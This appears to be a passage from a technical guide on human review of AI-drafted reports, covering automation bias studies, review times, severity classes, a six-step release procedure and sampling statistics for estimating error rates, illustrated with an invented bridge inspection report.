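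Seeing an answer first can influence an expert's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. For the most important figures, an engineer should therefore read the source table before looking at the draft.

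Highlighting the evidence saves time but may make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the supporting facts. Highlights made them about 15 seconds faster per answer but also more likely to accept it as correct. A reviewing screen could show each claim beside the full source passage and prompt the engineer to confirm the figure, unit and date separately. The developer should test the screen with planted errors, since reviewers may like a layout that makes them less careful.

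*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who used AI for documentation. They reported verifying an average of 70 per cent of what it drafted, and those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less. The survey can't show whether these clinicians were sensibly skipping low-risk passages or overlooking errors.

Review time varies widely. Radiologists in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* needed about two to three minutes to check each report. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing a drafted note. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), editable AI drafts cut the time radiologists took to read a CT scan and write the report from 26 to 13 minutes, but the study did not test whether the reports stayed as accurate. Drafts can also add work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider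 Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of their AI-drafted replies.

Checking every claim in a long report may take too much time. At an assumed one minute per claim, checking the 200-claim report would take more than three hours. Reviewing 12 flagged claims, 20 critical ones and a random sample of 30 others would take about an hour, but this saves time only if someone has already decided which claims are critical.

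### A release procedure

Severity classes let the engineer spend the most time on errors that could do the most harm. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026) describes a checker that grades its flags as critical, major or minor. For the invented bridge, the classes could be:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could change a decision about safety or repairs | Section loss in the wrong unit | The engineer compares every such claim with its source, whether or not a check flagged it |
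| Major | Could mislead a reader, but would not change such a decision | A wrong year of construction | An editor corrects it or marks a gap before release |
| Minor | Would not mislead a reader about the bridge | A wrong page number in a citation | An editor corrects it and records it |

An expert in the field should define the classes and review the grades. For its tests, *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors it classed as clinically significant, but radiologists graded 71 per cent of the planted hallucinations as insignificant. Grading a critical claim as minor is a more dangerous mistake, because the claim would skip the engineer's review.

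The release procedure has six steps:

1. The system records the versions of the models, prompts and source documents.
2. An editor resolves every flag. The checks then run again on the changed sentences and on any summary or table that repeats them.
3. The engineer compares the report with a list of required items, written before drafting. Each item must be present or have a marked gap. For the bridge, the list would include the section loss at every pier, the change since 2024 and any part that the inspector could not reach.
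4. The engineer checks every critical claim against its source.
5. Another expert checks a random sample of the remaining claims, without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checks.
6. The engineer releases the report or holds it back, and records the reason.

One critical error should stop the release. If reviewers find an error in the sample, they should search for others of the same kind, because a wrong unit in one table may have affected every figure taken from it. A report with marked gaps can still go out if the reader can make the decision without the missing information.

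A report may contain errors even if a sample of its claims has none. If a share p of claims is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. This limit is slightly lower than that of the Wilson interval. With no errors in 60 claims, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent, and with none in 300, about 1 per cent.

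A sample can easily miss the few errors in a single report, so sampling is better for monitoring the pipeline over many reports than for clearing one of them. To show that a 200-claim report has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, the experts would need to check roughly 5,700 claims and find no errors. These claims should come from many reports, because errors within one report tend to cluster.

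The cardiology study included an audit of this kind. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and the researchers estimated that 3.2 per cent of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.7 to 6.7. At that rate, 200 accepted claims would contain about six errors. Masimov and colleagues call this the miss rate, but it is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, not the share of errors that the check missed. A single run of their pipeline missed about 60 per cent of the known hallucinations. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the first could make a check look much better than it is.

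Audit results, like a measured miss rate, apply only to the pipeline that produced the reports, so a change of model, prompt or search method calls for a new audit. Suppliers may also change a product without notice, and Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change during their study. RG-MVR's poor results at a second hospital and GPT-5's on the new legal questions suggest that new kinds of documents or questions also call for a retest.

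Sources can become outdated even if the software stays the same. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) cites an expert's estimate that about a fifth of authoritative medical sources become outdated within five years. But an older source is sometimes the right one, as with the 2024 bridge record. In a Japanese medical negligence case, the court judges the doctor by the medical knowledge at the time of treatment, but uses the latest knowledge to decide whether the treatment caused the harm. Each report should therefore state the date its sources apply to. If a new inspection record for the bridge arrives before release, the engineer has to recheck every claim that cites the old one, and the 12 per cent becomes the earlier figure in the comparison.
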